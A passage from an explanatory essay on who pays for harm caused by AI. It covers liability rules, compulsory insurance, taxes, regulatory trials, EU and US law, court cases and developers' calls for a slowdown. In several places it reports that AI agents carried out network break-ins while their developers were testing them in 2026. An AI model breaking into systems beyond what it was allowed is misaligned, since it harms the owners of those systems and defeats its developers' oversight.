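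Howard also writes that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The break-ins of 2026 are a problem for this view, because the models did the damage while their developers were still testing them. Howard could answer that running an agent on a network is already a use, but then the developer is the user and should pay under his own rule.

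Making users pay also fails when they are anonymous or poor. A fraudster who steals $10 million, spends it and owns only $10,000 cannot cover the damages, just as a developer that causes a catastrophe cannot. If the developer shared the liability, it would have a reason to watch for fraud among its customers. It could not monitor the users of an open model, so making developers pay for every misuse could end the free release of powerful models. That would worry Howard, who fears a society in which only a few companies have full access to the most powerful technology.

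Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, worries that lawsuits would harm innovation. He describes a "liability wall" that protects American software developers, who disclaim responsibility in the terms that users accept. Courts stopped enforcing such disclaimers for physical products decades ago. Ball credits software with much of America's recent growth. He doubts that the wall will protect AI for long, and he fears that judges will replace it with broad strict liability that no legislature voted for.

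He suggests that AI systems could negotiate a separate contract for each business customer. A developer might cover most of a florist's risks but fewer of a hospital's. In return for taking part, the developer would be protected from other lawsuits.

A reader replied that this misses the main question in the liability debate, because an injured third party has no contract with the developer. Ball's contracts could include compensation for third parties, but the two sides negotiating would have little reason to be generous to someone who isn't there. Lawmakers would have to set a minimum, and the third party's protection would then come from the law rather than the contract. Ball says his scheme probably could not cover catastrophes. He also thinks liability deters them only weakly, because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses.

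### What insurers could add

An insurer can pay claims that would bankrupt its customer. It also has its own money at stake, so it may inspect the customer, charge more for unsafe practices or refuse cover. But an insured firm has less to lose from an accident and may take less care, which economists call moral hazard.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers make an industry safer. Insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research in some industries, but in others they have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking. Trout finds that insurers have the most room to improve safety in catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers, because market pressure is weakest there. They have less room with faulty products, because customers already punish the firms that sell them.

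Trout recommends that governments require a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. The rule would bar a developer from setting up its own insurer, since the developer would then still bear the loss. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. According to the notice of a talk at Harvard College (2026), Weil also supports compulsory insurance and would require more cover for more dangerous models.

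A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make the leading developers jointly responsible for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot pay for. Similar arrangements in American states protect policyholders when an insurer fails. Five developers worth $400 billion each could together pay at most $2 trillion of the $5 trillion. Each would at least have a strong reason to find out whether the others were being careful. But a careful developer could fairly complain about having to pay for a reckless one.

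### The price of unchecked work

Liability also affects how much of an AI agent's work a firm bothers to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use the term "priced liability wedge" for how far the risk in unchecked work actually costs the firm money. In their model, the cost to the firm is

ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

Here ℓ is the wedge, L is the amount of work the agents do, s is the share that people can reliably check, and τ measures how well the agents do what people intended.

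Suppose agents complete a million tasks, 5% of them badly, and people check 60%. That leaves 20,000 uncaught bad results. Each does $100 of harm, but the firm pays only ℓ = $10 of it. Checking another 100,000 tasks at $1 each would catch 5,000 more bad results. This would prevent $500,000 of harm at a cost of $100,000, but it would save the firm only $50,000, so the firm doesn't do it. It would if ℓ rose above $20. If ℓ were zero, the firm would have no financial reason to check anything for other people's benefit.

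(The numbers are invented, and the model doesn't estimate ℓ for real firms. The securities filings in the incident research suggest that it is much lower for harm to society than for system failures.)

Catalini and colleagues expect strict liability and compulsory insurance to change what AI companies sell. Once failures are expensive, customers will prefer a company that guarantees the result and can afford to honour the guarantee. Firms may also try to save money by using one AI system to check another. They warn that this can create false confidence, because both systems may miss the same errors.

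### When developers hold back without being forced

Some developers would restrain themselves even without liability. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show when this happens in a model with one developer and N other people. Each sale is worth v to the buyer, after subtracting any harm the buyer expects to suffer, and the developer charges that amount. Each sale also does harm e to every person, including the developer. The developer releases the product if

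v > e

but society gains only if

v > (N + 1) × e

When e is very small, releasing the product is good for both the developer and society. When e is larger than v, the developer holds the product back, which is also better for society. This supports the optimists, because a selfish developer will not release a product that would cost it more than it would earn. For values of e in between, the developer releases the product and society is worse off.

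The middle range, where a sale harms society but the developer keeps selling, is very wide. With a million people and a product worth $100, society starts to lose when each sale costs each person about a hundredth of a cent. The developer doesn't stop until its own share of the harm reaches $100 per sale, and by then each sale does about $100 million of harm in total. The range widens as the population grows.

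The developer shows even less restraint if buyers overlook harm to themselves. Suppose they value the product at $150 before counting the $50 of harm it does them. If they overlook that harm, the developer can charge $150 instead of $100. The developer doesn't bear the buyers' harm, and the higher price makes it willing to tolerate more harm to everyone else.

Making the developer pay for all the damage would solve the problem if the developer agreed with everyone else about the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic. If a sale brings in $100 and the developer expects to pay $20 in damages, it will release the product even if the rest of society expects damages of $200. The developer also ignores damages beyond what it can pay.

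A regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, based on the regulator's estimate of the harm. This can correct the final decision to release a product, but it doesn't reliably correct the size of the trial beforehand. The right charge for the trial depends on what the developer privately believes, and the developer could lower its bill by pretending to be pessimistic.

The policy that works best in the model has two stages. The regulator first decides whether the product needs a trial and how many people may take part. Based on the results, it then either permits general release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. Since 2015, British regulators have let financial firms test new services on limited groups of customers, and several governments have run similar trials of self-driving cars.

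The model makes two generous assumptions. The first is that society's estimate of the risk is correct and that the regulator has that estimate. The second is that harm stops when the developer withdraws the product. This may be nearly true of an online chatbot, but no regulator can withdraw an open AI model from everyone who has downloaded it.

### Taxing AI

A tax is easier to collect than damages, because nobody has to prove who caused a particular injury. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue that a tax can discourage harmful activity, pay for government oversight, and move money to people harmed by AI. In the United States, Congress can also pass a tax with a simple majority when other regulation would need more votes.

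Taxes suit measurable harms, such as the strain that data centres put on the electricity supply. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Catastrophic risk is much harder to tax because nobody knows its probability or size. A tax on electricity would also cost a careful developer as much as a careless one. Companies may pay it and continue as before, and injured people get the money only if the government chooses to spend it on them.

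### What an injured third party can collect today

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had harmed them. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because governments were unlikely to agree on it. The EU did pass revised product liability rules, which treat software, including AI, as a product and apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without having to prove carelessness, even if they never used the product. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective.

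The rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. If someone used AI to make a nude image from a woman's photograph, she would have to show both a defect and a recognised psychological injury. A company in Hugging Face's position could not claim, because only individuals can. The developer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless national law removes that defence.

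The EU's AI Act gives victims no compensation, and the fines go to the public budget. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion can be fined at most €1.5 billion, however much damage it causes. In early December the Commission was planning to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins by their agents during testing, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

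American states have mostly required developers to disclose information. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, but victims get no new right to sue. New York passed a similar law. Another California law helps victims more directly by barring developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the system acted on its own. This removes one of the excuses that Mukherjee and Chang describe, though the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

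Third parties have had mixed results in American courts. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025. The judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings to users and its efforts to reduce such errors, although these had not prevented the false claim about Walters.

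In 2019, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system hit two people standing beside a parked car in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and the company said it would appeal. The injuries were physical and everyone knew which car had caused them, which is rarely the case when someone is harmed by a fake video or a stolen password.

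Users also made progress that year, when the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI allowed her to argue that the app was a defective product, though the parties settled before trial. But Hyperdimensional explains that since 1998, influential guidance for American judges has recommended weighing the risks of a product's design against its usefulness, a test closer to negligence than to strict liability.

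Insurers could pay some of these claims, but many are trying to limit their exposure. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered them wording that excludes generative AI from general business cover. Other insurers have begun to sell policies specifically for AI errors, including one that the start-up Armilla launched through Lloyd's of London in 2025. A third party benefits only if the policy covers harm to outsiders and the insured firm is liable. According to Trout, most policies also exclude catastrophic risks, so he wants the law to require cover for them.

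### Developers who ask for restraint

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

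*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) describes the law Amodei wants. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but a developer that built a much stronger model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

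A company might make these requests because it wants to be more careful but expects its rivals to overtake it if it slows down alone. A market leader might also make them to burden smaller competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, took the second view and called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

Parts of the plan fit each interpretation. A large company can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small one can. The waiting period and the power to block training would mostly restrict the developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A selfish motive would not make the plan bad. DuPont stood to gain from selling substitutes for CFCs, but the ban still protected the ozone layer.

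Developers who make such an agreement among themselves risk being sued under antitrust law. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company on 18 September, arguing that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exception for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

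The subscribers have a legitimate interest, because a slowdown could deprive them of better products. Antitrust law protects customers from companies that agree to offer them less, so it is poorly suited to a case in which offering customers less might protect everyone else.

Regulators can also misjudge harm, and they rarely bear the consequences of their mistakes either. An official who approves a dangerous product may face a public inquiry, but if the official blocks a useful one, the people it would have helped may never find out. Weil says that American liability rules and safety regulation have together almost entirely stifled nuclear power, although it has proved much safer than coal or gas. As a result, people who had no part in those decisions breathed more coal smoke.

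Howard expects a body that licenses AI models to become extremely powerful and easy for established companies to capture. Guerreiro and colleagues also warn of capture and of compliance costs that stifle innovation, even though their model favours approval by a regulator. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans, who argues that people learn about AI's harms partly by using it, so faster adoption may be better if it can be reversed.

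Regulators can also be too lenient. The EPA's 1985 study of leaded petrol left out most of the harm to children and still justified a much stricter limit, so earlier regulators had even less idea how much harm their delay was doing. A government can repeal a bad rule more easily than it can recall a downloaded model, but the history of nuclear power suggests that it may leave the rule in place for decades.
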